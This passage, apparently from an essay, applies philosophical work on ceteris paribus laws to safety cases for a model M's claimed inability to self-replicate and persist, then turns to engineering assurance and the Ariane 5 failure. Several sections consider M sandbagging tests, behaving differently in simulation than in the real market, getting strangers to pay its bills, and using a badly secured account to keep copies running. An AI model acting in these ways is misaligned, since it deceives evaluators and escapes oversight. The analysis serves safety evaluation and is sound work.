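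The claim "M will use a skill if its instructions tell it to" resembles Schiffer's example. Some exceptions to it can be described in terms of aims and beliefs, for instance that M believes it is being tested and aims to fail. Others may be patterns of numbers inside the network that correspond to no aim or belief, and a safety case that excludes only bad motives would miss them.

### A claim about a stated population

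Earman and Roberts don't think any of this makes psychology or economics second-rate, because in their view a good science need not state laws at all. They first propose a respectable reading of a hedged law, as a generalization that is approximately true in most of the cases to which people mean to apply it. The second law of thermodynamics fits this reading. It rules out any decrease of entropy (roughly, disorder) in a closed system. The jittering of particles under a low-power microscope shows tiny violations, but physicists know that violations on an everyday scale are extremely unlikely. Yet physicists generally don't attach "other things being equal" to this law. Psychologists and economists do attach it to theirs, but they can't say precisely what "most cases" means. Earman and Roberts conclude that the phrase marks work in progress, where the researcher thinks there is a definite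 generalization close to the stated one but hasn't found it yet.

Earman and colleagues imagine a cancer specialist who says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal. Taken literally, they think, this means that smoking causes cancer unless it doesn't. But she can explain why she says this rather than the opposite. Smokers are more likely than non-smokers to have lung cancer, and in the laboratory, compounds from tobacco smoke turn normal cells cancerous at a higher rate than usual. Scientists know how to test both findings, and the hedged sentence is a convenient abbreviation for them.

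Earman and Roberts give a general form for such findings. Within a stated population H, two quantities P and S tend to rise together in every group whose members are alike in listed respects V₁ to Vₙ. Their example is Paige's 1975 study of political activity among farmers. H is the human population between 1948 and 1970, P is how politically active the cultivators are, and S describes their economic relations with people who don't cultivate the land. One of the V's is whether there are progressive urban parties nearby. The claim can turn out false, and it may help to explain particular political events. Earman and Roberts object only to the further conclusion that P and S go together "other things being equal", which they consider empty.

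In *Do Statistical Laws Solve the 'Problem of Provisos'?* (2014), Reutlinger objects that the statistical account doesn't get rid of the conditions that nobody can spell out. The farm study illustrates how they might return. Its result needs no hedge as a summary of the years 1948 to 1970, but anyone applying it to 1975 has to assume that nothing relevant has changed since 1970, and that assumption is as open-ended as any that Lange described. Earman and Roberts can reply that their claim never covered 1975. That reply protects the claim, but people usually want to know about cases outside the data.

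Reutlinger also argues that idealized laws are hard to read as purely statistical. A law about gas molecules that take up no space, for example, is hard to read as a report of how often something happens, because there are no such molecules to count. According to Reutlinger and Unterhuber, Roberts had changed his position by 2014 and now defended hedged laws, which he interpreted as vague statistical statements.

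### The claim about M without its hedge

The claim about M has two conditions, that nobody outside helps it and that its developer did not train it to hide the skill. The author can make the first one definite in the way that physicists did for the metal bar, by drawing a boundary and saying what may cross it:

> During the 30 days, M and its copies receive nothing from outside except $500 on the first day, public web pages, and whatever they buy at listed prices.

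A gift from a stranger, a password from another model, and an engineer restarting a crashed copy all violate this condition, even if the author foresaw none of them. The boundary may be in the wrong place, since a stranger could post useful advice on a public web page, but readers can see where it is and object.

The condition about hiding the skill is already definite, but it is too narrow to support the step from 20 failures to "M lacks the skill". That step needs the wider proviso that nothing except a lack of skill or bad luck made M fail, and no measurable quantity covers everything this excludes in the way that stress covers hammers and casings. On Earman and Roberts's view the author should therefore stop short of that step and report a statistical claim:

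> When this version of M attempts the task in this simulated market, with these instructions and $500, fewer than 14% of attempts produce a copy that lasts 30 days (95% confidence, from no successes in 20 independent attempts).

The 14% is the highest true success rate, p, at which 20 failures in a row would still have at least a 5% chance. That chance is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.139.

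A developer who had secretly trained M to fail could sign this statement honestly, because it covers only how often M succeeds under these conditions, not what M could do under others. Anyone with the simulation can test the statement by running another 200 attempts. But it is no longer an inability claim, and a regulator deciding whether to allow M's release needs to know what M can do in the real market. To apply the result there, she must assume that the simulation and the real market don't differ in any relevant way. If M can tell the two apart and fails only in the simulation, the 14% figure may be correct and still not help her predict what M will do after release.

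## The view that every exception needs an independent explanation

When a hedged claim seems to fail, its defenders usually reply that something interfered. Earman and colleagues think this makes the claim untestable unless its author can say in advance what would count as interference. But some philosophers would let the author leave the condition unspecified, as long as something explains each exception and there is evidence for it besides the exception itself.

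### Completers

Schiffer doubted that anyone could complete the claim that people who want something take steps to get it. *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* (2007) lists some exceptions to a similar claim, such as a person getting distracted from her goal or suddenly having a severe brain haemorrhage. Psychologists have no theory of haemorrhages, but neurologists do. Fodor argued in 1987 that some more basic science could probably describe whatever psychologists leave out, and suggested neurology, biochemistry or "at worst physics" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

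He called the missing factors completers. Take the claim that thirsty people drink, other things being equal. Many different brain states can amount to being thirsty, and Fodor calls each of them a realizer of thirst. A further factor is a completer for one of these states if it meets three conditions:

- The brain state and the factor together guarantee that the person drinks.
- The brain state alone does not guarantee it.
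- The factor alone does not guarantee it.

A completer for thirst might consist of water within reach, working muscles and no stronger wish to do something else. In the simplest version of the account, the hedged claim is true if every realizer has a completer, and exceptions occur when the completer is missing.

Fodor accepted Schiffer's objection that some brain states probably have no completer for a given effect. He therefore added that such a state does not count against the claim if it has completers for many other laws about thirst. Fischer Servi explains that a brain state that systematically failed to produce the effects of thirst would not be thirst, so one failure can be excused if the state produces most of them.

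Peter Mott showed in 1992 that Fodor's amendment allows too many exceptions. Under it, "other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt" comes out true even if no realizer of thirst has a completer for eating salt. Each realizer counts as a permitted exception because the same brain states have completers for many other laws about thirst. One repair is to require that enough of the realizers have completers for eating salt itself. Even this may not work, because a thirsty person who believed that salt relieves thirst would presumably eat some, and her belief could then be part of a completer.

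Mott also argued that the simplest version contradicts itself. Suppose that, other things being equal, thirsty people drink, but thirsty people who think the water is poisoned don't. A brain state that amounts to being thirsty and thinking the water is poisoned is presumably also a state of being thirsty, so it has a completer for drinking. So thirsty people who think the water is poisoned do drink, other things being equal, which contradicts the second supposition. Fischer Servi doubts two of the premises, because the brain state for a combination of mental states may not realize each of them separately, and because some psychological laws may fail only for physical reasons, as when a newborn that wants milk doesn't search for the breast.

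### A promise to explain

In 1995 the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compared a ceteris paribus clause to a cheque. Anyone who hedges a claim with such a clause promises that each exception has an explanation that wasn't invented just to save the claim. If an exception has no such explanation, the cheque was "no good to begin with". The person making the claim doesn't need to list the explanatory factors beforehand, because she has to explain an exception only when it turns up.

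Earman and Roberts set out the conditions in full. In slightly simplified form, "other things being equal, all Fs are Gs" is true and not empty if:

1. F and G are the kinds of properties that can appear in laws. (This excludes contrived properties, such as being green if examined before 2030 and otherwise blue.)
2. Every F either is a G or fails to be one because of some other fact, which explains the failure either alone or together with the law. This fact must be explanatorily independent of the failure.
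3. There is at least one actual F for which either the law explains why it is a G, or an independent fact explains why it isn't.

A fact is explanatorily independent of a failure if it also explains something else that neither follows logically from the failure nor depends causally on it. Suppose a thirsty woman stays in her chair because she has had a stroke. The stroke also explains the bleeding on her brain scan. Her staying in the chair neither caused the bleeding nor implies it, so the stroke meets the requirement. In other cases the explanation needs the law as well. For example, unsupported objects fall, other things being equal, but a helium balloon rises because the surrounding air pushes it up with a force greater than its weight.

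The discovery of Neptune provided the promised independent explanation for the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, but the physicists who blamed disturbances for Ehrenhaft's results never fully provided the independent explanation they had promised.

### Spheres and kangaroos

Earman and Roberts reply with a counterexample, the claim that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. Copper balls conduct electricity, but glass marbles are an exception. The molecular structure of glass explains why marbles don't conduct, and it also explains some of their thermal properties. The same goes for rubber balls and wooden beads. Every exception has an independent explanation, so the claim meets all three conditions, even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity.

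Fischer Servi gives a more worrying example from psychology. Suppose a protein prevents a man from getting cancer and also plays a part in vascular disease. The claim that he will get cancer if he is depressed, other things being equal, then meets the conditions even if depression has no effect on cancer. Researchers could use the same method to turn any well-understood fact about the body into what looks like a psychological law.

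She considers requiring that the interfering factor explain the exception only in combination with F. This excludes the protein, which prevents cancer whether or not Bob is depressed. Unfortunately, it also excludes the stroke that kept the thirsty woman in her chair, because a stroke can stop someone from getting up whether or not she is thirsty.

The obvious remedy is to require that F be relevant to G. Earman and Roberts suspect this would be circular, because they think people understand this kind of relevance through the idea of a law, and Pietroski and Rey were trying to explain hedged laws.

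According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerhard Schurz proved in 2001 that any hedged claim in Pietroski and Rey's sense is almost empty. A hedged claim that Fs are Gs means only that, for every F, some independently identifiable cause determines whether it is a G. His example is "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo". When she doesn't see one, where the nearest kangaroos are can explain why. The claim that she won't see a kangaroo is equally acceptable, because something also explains the rare occasions when she does.

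In *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law* (2002), Woodward calls the main accounts of hedged laws "complete failures" on their own terms. One of his examples is the claim that all charged particles accelerate at *n* metres per second squared, where *n* can be any number. A particle with mass *m* and charge *q* will accelerate at that rate in an electric field of strength *mn/q*, if nothing else acts on it. The charge alone does not guarantee this acceleration, and neither does the field, which has no such effect on an uncharged particle. The field is therefore a completer, so the claim counts as a hedged law whether *n* is 10 or 10,000. *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* gives another of his examples, that all human beings speak French, for which a childhood among French speakers might serve as a completer.

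Woodward suggests testing causal claims, such as that a drug causes recovery from a type of tumour, by randomised experiment instead of looking for completers. Experiments can also show whether F is relevant to G without starting from a law, by testing whether changing F alone would change G. Hammering a copper ball into a cube doesn't change how it conducts, so its shape is irrelevant. But requiring relevance isn't enough to exclude the claim about charged particles. The number in that claim is arbitrary, but the charge is relevant, because changing a particle's charge in an electric field changes its acceleration.

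### What survives the counterexamples

Pietroski and Rey offered their conditions as sufficient, and these examples show that they aren't. But none of the examples is a respectable hedged claim with an exception that nothing explains. So each exception may still need an independent explanation, even if many bad claims also meet this requirement.

Schurz's result suggests a limit to this view too. If some events are partly random, an exception need not have an explanation. A drug that cures nine patients in ten may fail to cure the tenth by chance, which doesn't weaken the claim that it usually works. But an unexplained success does count against the claim that M cannot do something, even if the success was lucky. If M has a 5% chance of keeping a copy running for 30 days, then it can do so on some attempts, and someone who wanted it to succeed could let it try 50 times.

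Pietroski and Rey's conditions require that an explanation exist, but not that anyone find it by a particular time. A developer could therefore claim for years that somebody must have helped M and that the evidence will turn up. The claim might be true, but a regulator who has to decide about M this month can't do much with that possibility, so a safety case needs the explanation itself.

### The mechanism the claim is about

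Strevens (2012) argues in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges* that when scientists put forward a causal generalization, they usually have a particular causal mechanism in mind, even if they know nothing about how it works. On his account, "other things being equal, Fs are G" means that being F brings about G through this mechanism whenever the conditions for its successful operation hold. Everything the mechanism needs must be present, and nothing must interfere with it or undo its effect afterwards.

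Strevens's example is the claim that ravens are black, other things being equal. A bleached raven is no counterexample, because the claim is about the natural process that colours ravens. Suppose scientists then find a population of grey ravens that seem otherwise normal, and conclude that the claim is false. Decades later they discover that an industrial pollutant had been blocking one of the birds' metabolic pathways. He thinks they would then say that the grey ravens had been irrelevant all along. Their claim had always excluded the pollutant, although nobody could have said so at the time.

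People can pick out a mechanism without understanding it. Henrietta Leavitt noticed that certain stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud varied in brightness in a similar way, and that a star's period was related to its luminosity, but she did not know what made them vary. Strevens takes her hypothesis to cover all stars that vary by the same mechanism as the ones she studied, whatever it is, so a star that varies for a different reason is outside the hypothesis even if it looks similar through a telescope.

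This supplies most of what was missing. No process leads from being spherical to conducting electricity, or from looking right to seeing a kangaroo, so these claims are false. An electric field does accelerate charged particles, but by different amounts in different fields, so the claim about *n* is false too. To get these results, Strevens takes causal mechanisms for granted and assumes that there is a fact about when two cases involve the same mechanism. He admits that scientists sometimes fail to pick out any mechanism, as chemists did when they wrote about phlogiston.

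Strevens also accepts that scientists may not know what their hypothesis predicts in a particular situation, because they may not know whether the mechanism's operating conditions hold. This is awkward for a safety case. His account gives the claim about ravens a definite meaning, but the scientists needed decades to find out whether the grey ravens counted against it. Until they found the pollutant, they were right to treat the birds as evidence against the claim.

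Strevens does not let people choose the mechanism after a hypothesis has failed. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment, a relationship known as Phillips's hypothesis, but later both rose together. Strevens notes that a mechanism does work as the hypothesis describes, provided people's expectations about inflation stay the same. But the economists meant the hypothesis to describe the real post-war economy, where expectations could easily change. It was false as a claim about that economy, and saying later that it was only ever about this mechanism does not save it.

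### When the developer says that someone helped

An exception to an inability claim is a success at the task. Suppose M keeps a copy running for 30 days because it is good at managing servers. That skill explains both this success and M's high scores on ordinary tests of server administration. Under Pietroski and Rey's conditions, even M's own competence would therefore qualify as an independent factor that excuses the success, so the success would not refute the claim that M cannot do the task.

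Strevens's account suggests how to block this. His examples are mostly about what a mechanism brings about, but an author can also name a mechanism and say what it does *not* bring about. The claim about M concerns what M achieves by its own actions with the resources it is given, so a success counts against the claim unless something outside M explains it.

Suppose a developer gives M $500 and lets it try the task in the real market. Rent costs $20 a day and the copy earns nothing, so the money will run out after 25 days. On day 31 the copy is still answering requests, and the developer says someone helped.

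In one version of the story, investigators find a payment company's record that a stranger paid $200 into the copy's account on day 24, enough for another ten days. The payment also explains a $200 drop in the stranger's bank balance, which would have happened even if the copy had crashed on day 26, so the evidence for help doesn't depend on M's success. The payment made a difference because the account would otherwise have been empty. If the copy had already had $400 to spare, the same record would show that someone sent money but not that M needed it.

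Even this good explanation removes a counterexample without adding any support for the claim, because M might have found the money elsewhere if the stranger hadn't paid. It also covers only the days after the original $500 ran out. No copy lasted beyond day nine in the 20 simulated attempts, and the stranger's money on day 24 does not explain how this one got that far. The real market may be easier than the simulated one, or M may not have been trying in the simulations.

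In the other version there is no payment record. The developer reasons that M can't do this alone, that the copy survived, and that somebody must therefore have paid. The only evidence of help is the success itself, together with the claim that the success has put in doubt. Suppose that secret help occurs in 1% of attempts, that a copy with help always succeeds, and that a copy without help succeeds with probability *p*. By Bayes's rule, the probability that someone helped, given that the copy succeeded, is:

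0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99*p*)

This comes to about 99% if *p* is one in 10,000, and about 17% if *p* is 5%. The developer's conclusion is reasonable only for someone who already believes that *p* is tiny. The 20 simulated failures don't establish that *p* is tiny, because they would not be very surprising if *p* were 5%.

Inferring hidden help from a success can still give the developer a good reason to look for that help, just as the orbit of Uranus gave astronomers a good reason to look for Neptune. But if the developer searches the payment records and the copy's messages and finds nothing, that should count against the explanation, as long as help would probably have left a trace there.

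The requirement also applies to each exception separately, which can hide a pattern. Suppose M succeeds in ten attempts, and each time investigators find a payment from a different stranger. Every success has a well-documented explanation, but together the payments suggest something a regulator would want to know, that M is good at getting strangers to pay its bills.

The biggest gap concerns the claim's other condition, that the developer did not train M to hide the skill. If the developer did train M to hide it, and M fails every test as intended, there are no successes to explain, so the inability claim meets the requirement. M's failures are exceptions to a different claim, that M uses its skills when instructed to, but the test logs don't reveal that they are exceptions. An evaluator would need other evidence, such as M's training records, to find that out.

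## The view that shared practice and a stated range give a condition content

Pietroski and Rey let someone who makes a hedged claim wait until an exception turns up and then explain it. Marc Lange thinks people can often tell beforehand what would count as interference, even if nobody could write it all down. *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (Lange 2002) gives an example from the eighteenth-century British navy. Only aristocrats became commissioned officers, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, or someone committed fraud, or he had shown unusual gallantry as a common sailor, "or something like that". A historian would know roughly how to extend the list. It would include a man who blackmailed an admiral into promoting him, because that is enough like fraud, but not a man who was merely tall.

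Lange thinks such a clause has a meaning if people agree well enough on which similarities matter that comparing a new factor with the standard examples can give them a compelling reason for or against calling it "disturbing". They must be able to give this reason without first finding out how the case turned out. They need not agree instantly, since some cases take thought. Instant agreement wouldn't be enough, because everyone might be wrong.

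### Ruby, nylon and DNA

According to the law of definite proportions, a chemical compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Water, for example, has about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. Ruby is an exception. In its network of aluminium and oxygen atoms, chromium atoms randomly replace some of the aluminium atoms, which are similar in size and bond in similar ways. One ruby can have five times as much chromium per gram of oxygen as another. Polyoxyethylene is an exception for a different reason. Its molecules are chains of a small repeated unit with different groups of atoms at the ends, and these end groups make up a smaller share of the mass in longer chains.

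Lange suggests reading the law's ceteris paribus clause as "unless the compound is like ruby or like polyoxyethylene or something like that". A chemist who knows why these two vary can apply the clause to other compounds. Olivine is like ruby, because magnesium and iron can replace each other in it, and nylon is like polyoxyethylene. She can work this out from their structure without weighing anything. She also knows the clause doesn't cover samples that differ only because they contain different isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses.

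Earman and Roberts might call this clause lazy, since a chemist could instead write "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer". Lange replies that people learn what a network solid is by learning how a substance must resemble ruby, so the technical term is no more explicit than the comparison. The new wording also leaves out DNA, which isn't a network solid because it comes in separate molecules, and strictly speaking isn't a polymer because its repeated units come in two kinds. Yet its proportions vary for both familiar reasons, since some units can replace others and the molecules differ in length.

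An opponent could try again with "unless its units can replace one another or its molecules vary in length", which covers all of these compounds. But someone may then have to explain what counts as a unit. Lange expects such explanations to be needed, case by case, for as long as chemists find new compounds, and he regards this as "business as usual".

### The runner's excuses

Earman and Roberts worried that a scientific community could quietly change what counts as interference as the data come in. Lange answers that explicit wording doesn't guarantee honesty either. Chemists who had written "network solid or polymer" could come across DNA and all agree, wrongly, that it had been a polymer in their sense from the start. Others could still object, with good reason, that every standard polymer contains many identical small units and DNA doesn't. Lange thinks people can make the same kind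 of objection when someone misapplies a vague clause.

He contrasts this with a man called Jones, who says he can run a four-minute mile, ceteris paribus, and then fails. If nobody knew what the clause covered, Jones would have no basis for arguing that it covered muddy tracks. So Jones explains that it covers muddy tracks, leg injuries and anything similar. He then fails again, healthy and on a good track, and says that racing on the third Sunday in March is relevantly like racing in mud. Jones clearly doesn't mean anything definite by the clause, because no one could have explained before the race how the date would slow a runner down, as anyone could have done for mud.

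This suggests a check on the claim that M cannot keep a copy running for 30 days without outside help. The developer could describe the circumstances of each attempt to people who don't know which copies survived, and ask them which attempts involved outside help and why. If they can't answer until they hear the outcome, or change their answers when they hear it, then the outcome is determining what they count as outside help, as in the example of Jones's Sunday in March.

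Lange is right that no wording can force people to be honest, but a written definition makes dishonesty easier to detect. An outsider can check DNA against the words "many identical small units", but may have no text to check against if a company changes an unwritten understanding of "help".

### What scientists can afford to ignore

According to Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. Its discoverers did not know that gases depart slightly from the law because molecules take up space, exert forces on one another and stick to the walls of the container. Lange concludes that they can't have needed a full list of interfering factors to understand their own clause. They knew that the clause restricted the law to fairly low pressures, fairly high temperatures and purposes for which a small error doesn't matter.

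In Lange's view, scientists need to know only the factors that occur often enough, and cause large enough deviations, to make the law unreliable for its intended purposes. He accepts that a gas can therefore depart slightly from Boyle's law even when nothing that counts as a disturbing factor is present. He thinks of a hedged law as a rule of inference whose conclusions are close enough to the truth for the purpose, so it need not correspond to a perfect regularity. He quotes John Stuart Mill on the tides, which depend mostly on the sun and moon. The shape of the seabed and the wind's direction also affect the height and time of high water, but predictions that leave them out are still roughly right.

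A factor can have an enormous effect and still be negligible because it is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the economic law that prices fall when supply increases. A giant comet that wiped out all life on Earth would interfere with this law, but economists don't need to mention that possibility when they state it.

They can also leave out factors unrelated to their subject. Ecologists have proposed the formula S = cAᶻ for the number of species S of some group on an island of area A, where c and z are positive constants for that group of species and islands. If z is 0.3, an island ten times as large has about twice as many species. Crowded chicken farms are common and would make the formula inaccurate, but the formula is about how species spread and die out on islands on their own.

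### Tests that need no list

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 2002 that scientists test a law with a ceteris paribus clause in exactly the same way as one without. In both cases they must design the experiment to control for all interference, including kinds that no known theory describes. The clause at least makes this requirement explicit. In their *Editorial* for the journal issue that contained her paper and Lange's, Earman, Glymour and Mitchell (2002) note that she doesn't advocate ceteris paribus laws that nobody can state in a precise and closed form and that entail no strict or statistical regularities.

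Her argument gives hedged and unhedged laws the same standing, roughly as Hempel's provisos had already done, but it doesn't show that anyone can check whether the controls worked. Clark Glymour, one of the three editors, offers a different reassurance in the same issue, that people can reliably learn "in the limit" whether a ceteris paribus claim is true. With enough evidence, they would eventually settle on the right answer, but they might never know that they had reached it, so this reassurance isn't enough for a regulator who has to decide by a deadline.

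Randomised experiments control for factors that nobody has identified, at least when the condition is comparative, meaning that other factors need only be equal across the groups, not absent. Suppose the testers want to know whether a written guide to renting servers helps M's copies last longer. They plan 400 attempts and draw lots to choose the 200 in which M gets the guide. They don't know that the simulated payment system will run slowly in 120 of the 400. The draw will put about 60 of these in each group, usually within five or so. It will balance other factors in the same way, except those that the guide itself affects. If the copies with the guide last longer by more than chance would explain, the testers have good evidence that giving M the guide made the difference.

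The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a result strongly supports the claim only for the population from which the sample came. Drawing lots makes the two groups similar to each other, but it doesn't make them similar to other populations. If the guide helps only when payments are slow, as they were in 30% of these attempts, it would make no difference in a market where payments are always fast. To support a wider claim, the testers would have to repeat the experiment where the mix of other factors is different. A negative result is easier to generalise. If the guide makes no significant difference in this trial, that counts strongly against the claim that it helps in every population, since this population is one of them.

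Researchers often can't run randomised trials. Few people would let a researcher choose their diet for several years, for example, so nutritionists mostly observe what people eat and adjust the figures afterwards. *The epistemology of hedged laws* (Kowalenko 2011) discusses a study that linked eating at least five ounces of nuts a week to a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease in women. The study used a statistical model to estimate the difference that nuts make when age, body mass index, smoking, high blood pressure and several other recorded factors stay the same. Kowalenko argues that "other things being equal" refers to these factors. If a later model includes another factor, the meaning of the clause changes, but each version is precise.

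A report on M could define "normal conditions" in the same way, as a list of everything the testers held fixed or adjusted for. Readers would then know exactly what the phrase meant, but the list would not help with a factor that nobody recorded. Statistical adjustment protects against such factors less well than random assignment does. Kowalenko says that researchers expect the remaining interference to be negligible if they choose the most important factors well, but that expectation is itself a background condition.

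### Relations that hold over a stated range

Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, reject the idea that every successful explanation must appeal to a law. They ask instead whether a relation between two quantities is invariant, meaning that it still holds when an intervention changes one of them. An intervention on a quantity X sets it to a new value, disconnects it from its usual causes, and affects other things only through X. For example, a storm often follows when a barometer falls. Pushing the needle down with a finger intervenes on the reading but doesn't bring a storm, so the relation between the reading and the weather is not invariant.

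The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their definition more exactly. A relation Y = f(X) is invariant if, for at least two values of X, Y equals f(X) when an intervention sets X to that value. This condition is very easy to meet, but invariance comes in degrees, and a relation that holds over a wider range of values is more invariant. Suppose that each extra 100 millilitres of water a week makes a plant grow another centimetre, up to a litre a week, after which the roots rot. A gardener can state this range and test the relation within it by changing how much she waters the plant. She needn't call the relation a law or add "other things being equal" to it. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) adds that a generalization can be invariant even if it has exceptions or holds only for a limited place and time.

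The testers could give the claim about M a stated range too. Suppose they repeat the 20 attempts with rents of $5, $10 and $20 a day, and every copy stops by day nine at each rent. They can then report that M fails at rents from $5 to $20 a day. If the rent later falls to $1, readers can see that the tests didn't cover it.

The difficulty is with background variables, which affect the result but don't appear in the stated relation. Woodward and Hitchcock's minimum standard doesn't require a relation to hold when these variables change. If the developer trained M to fail, M will fail as consistently at $5 as at $20. The relation between rent and survival then holds over the whole range but doesn't show what M would do without that training.

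### Reading the clause as "normally"

Gerhard Schurz, who showed how little Pietroski and Rey's conditions rule out, proposed that many hedged claims outside physics mean "As are normally Bs". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account implies that P(B | A), the probability that an A is a B, is high. This probability is an objective frequency, so people can test the claim by counting how often As are Bs. For example, people who look to the right hardly ever see a kangaroo, so the claim that they normally do is false, whatever explains the kangaroos' absence.

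This view also allows for chance, which was a problem for the requirement that every exception have an explanation. A caesium-137 atom normally decays within 60 years, since about three quarters of them do, but no further condition would guarantee that a particular atom will.

Schurz expects high probabilities in biology, psychology and the social sciences because living things, and many products of culture, have to stay within a certain range of states to survive. Birds whose way of life depended on flying would have died out if most of them couldn't fly, so evolution explains why most can. This reason doesn't carry over to an inability claim. Training may select a model for doing well at its tasks, but nothing has selected M for being unable to rent computers, so anyone who says that M normally fails has to rely on counting cases.

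Wolfgang Spohn also reads the clause as "other things being normal", but he defines normality by what a rational person expects. A ranking function assigns a whole number to every possible world (a complete way things could be). The most normal worlds have rank 0, worlds with an exception have rank 1, worlds with an exception to the exception have rank 2, and so on. A hedged law holds if it is true in all worlds of rank 0. More generally, "if A, then normally B" is true if B is true in all the lowest-ranked worlds where A is true. So "birds normally fly" and "birds with broken wings normally don't fly" can both be true, because the second claim is about higher-ranked worlds.

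Schurz's probabilities and Spohn's ranks lead to the same rules for reasoning with claims about what is normal. Unlike a deductive proof, an inference from such a claim can fail when someone adds a premise. Suppose a model with a skill normally uses it when told to, and M fails 20 times. It is then reasonable to think M lacks the skill. If we then learn that the developer stood to gain from a low score, the inference is much weaker, although the earlier premises are still true.

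Smith, in *Ceteris Paribus Conditionals and Comparative Normalcy*, describes a sharper limit. Suppose it rained today and he says that on a dry day, other things being equal, he and his friends would have gone to the cricket. He doesn't know that a mechanical fault has stopped all the trains, so he couldn't have got there. On his account the sentence can still be true, because it is about the most normal dry days, when the trains run. It follows that "if A, then other things being equal B" can be true while A happens and B doesn't. Read this way, "M would fail, other things being equal" can be true even if the M that the company is about to release would succeed.

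### A field without settled examples

Chemists had little reason to argue about ruby or their theory of how atoms bond. AI developers have been writing safety cases for only a few years, and they may not have the shared understanding that Lange's account requires. Suppose everyone agrees that a stranger who pays M's rent is helping it from outside, and that a seller who rents it a computer at the listed price isn't. M then signs up for a month of free computer time that a company offers to all new customers. One evaluator says this is like the stranger's payment because M got something of value for nothing, while another says it is like the rental at the listed price because the offer was open to anyone. Both can give their reasons without knowing whether the copy survived, but their field may have no settled practice for deciding which similarity matters.

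People can even disagree about whether a shared practice exists. Lange mentions the disputed American election of 2000, when officials had to count ballots by "the intent of the voter". Five Supreme Court justices thought this standard was not explicit enough for ballot counters. Justice Stevens replied that it was no vaguer than "beyond a reasonable doubt", which courts use routinely.

A young field could build up its practice as courts do, by deciding cases, publishing the reasons and following them in later cases. It would still have to find out which factors matter most. Lange admits that the species formula may turn out not to be a law, because the number of species may depend on too many things, such as currents, storms, predators and the shape of the island. Twenty attempts in one simulated market can't show whether the survival of M's copies depends on a few large causes, as the tides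 do, or on too many, as the number of species may.

### When the exception is what matters

Economists can ignore comets because they want to predict ordinary prices. A regulator is interested in M partly because of rare events that could do great harm. Suppose that in one attempt in 1,000, M comes across a badly secured account and uses it to keep a copy running for months. "M normally fails" is then true of 99.9% of attempts. If people who use the released model start 50,000 attempts in a year, the expected number of long-lived copies is about 50.

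Lange's view can allow for this, since the purpose determines which factors are negligible. If the purpose is to prevent a rare disaster, a badly secured account counts as a disturbing factor even if one is found only once in 1,000 attempts. But the view was attractive because scientists didn't need to know about every small or rare influence. The lower the failure rate a regulator can accept, the more of these influences evaluators have to know about, so the view loses much of that advantage where the harm would be greatest.

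The 20 failures showed only that M's success rate in the simulation was probably below 14%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, the testers would also need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even these attempts would be evidence about the badly secured account only if whoever built the simulation had included such accounts and made them about as common as they are in the real market.

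Rarity is also less dependable when people can cause the exception on purpose. In an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward points out that drugs or brain surgery could make selfish people act unselfishly. Economists usually ignore this because it happens to so few of the people they study. But a model's developer, or a thief with a copy of the model, can retrain it at any time, and someone who wants M's copies to survive will look for badly secured accounts. The one in 1,000 figure is how often M came across such an account by chance, so it can't be used to estimate how often M would succeed for someone who had already found one.

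## The engineering view that assumptions should be recorded, attacked and monitored

A safety engineer has to say whether a plant may start up, whereas a philosopher of science can leave a claim undecided. The engineer accepts that every argument for starting the plant depends on assumptions, and she treats each one rather like a part that might wear out. Someone writes the assumption down, and someone takes responsibility for it. Other people try to show that it is false, and once the plant is running, someone watches for signs that it has failed.

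The responsible person often has the formal role of "risk owner". Feakins and colleagues explain that a risk owner decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In Britain, the risk owner can stop when reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it would gain, a rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Feakins and colleagues admit that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm seems infinite. They think ALARP eases this difficulty, but if the harm really were infinite, it is hard to see how any cost of reducing it could be disproportionate.

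### The number that grew too large

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to an assumption carried over from Ariane 4. Both rockets used almost the same inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Its software converted a quantity called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal speed, into a signed 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767.

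Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, and a number that depended on that speed grew too large for the software to handle. The software then shut down the inertial reference unit. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go. The calculation that caused the failure served no purpose after lift-off and was still running only because engineers had once wanted to be able to restart an interrupted Ariane countdown quickly.

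The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the computer's workload, and because they reasoned that these variables were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Several of the project's partners agreed to this. But the source code did not explain why the three variables were unprotected, and there was so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to find the assumption. The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

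In the terms used for model M, the condition was definite and had simply not been tested. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The project simulated whole flights, but with software stand-ins for the real units. The Board accepted the technical reasons for this but saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had already validated the unit.

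The people involved had discussed the assumption and agreed on it, but nobody compared the limit with the new rocket's trajectory. The Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limitations, which would have revealed the mismatch.

### Assumptions that travel with a component

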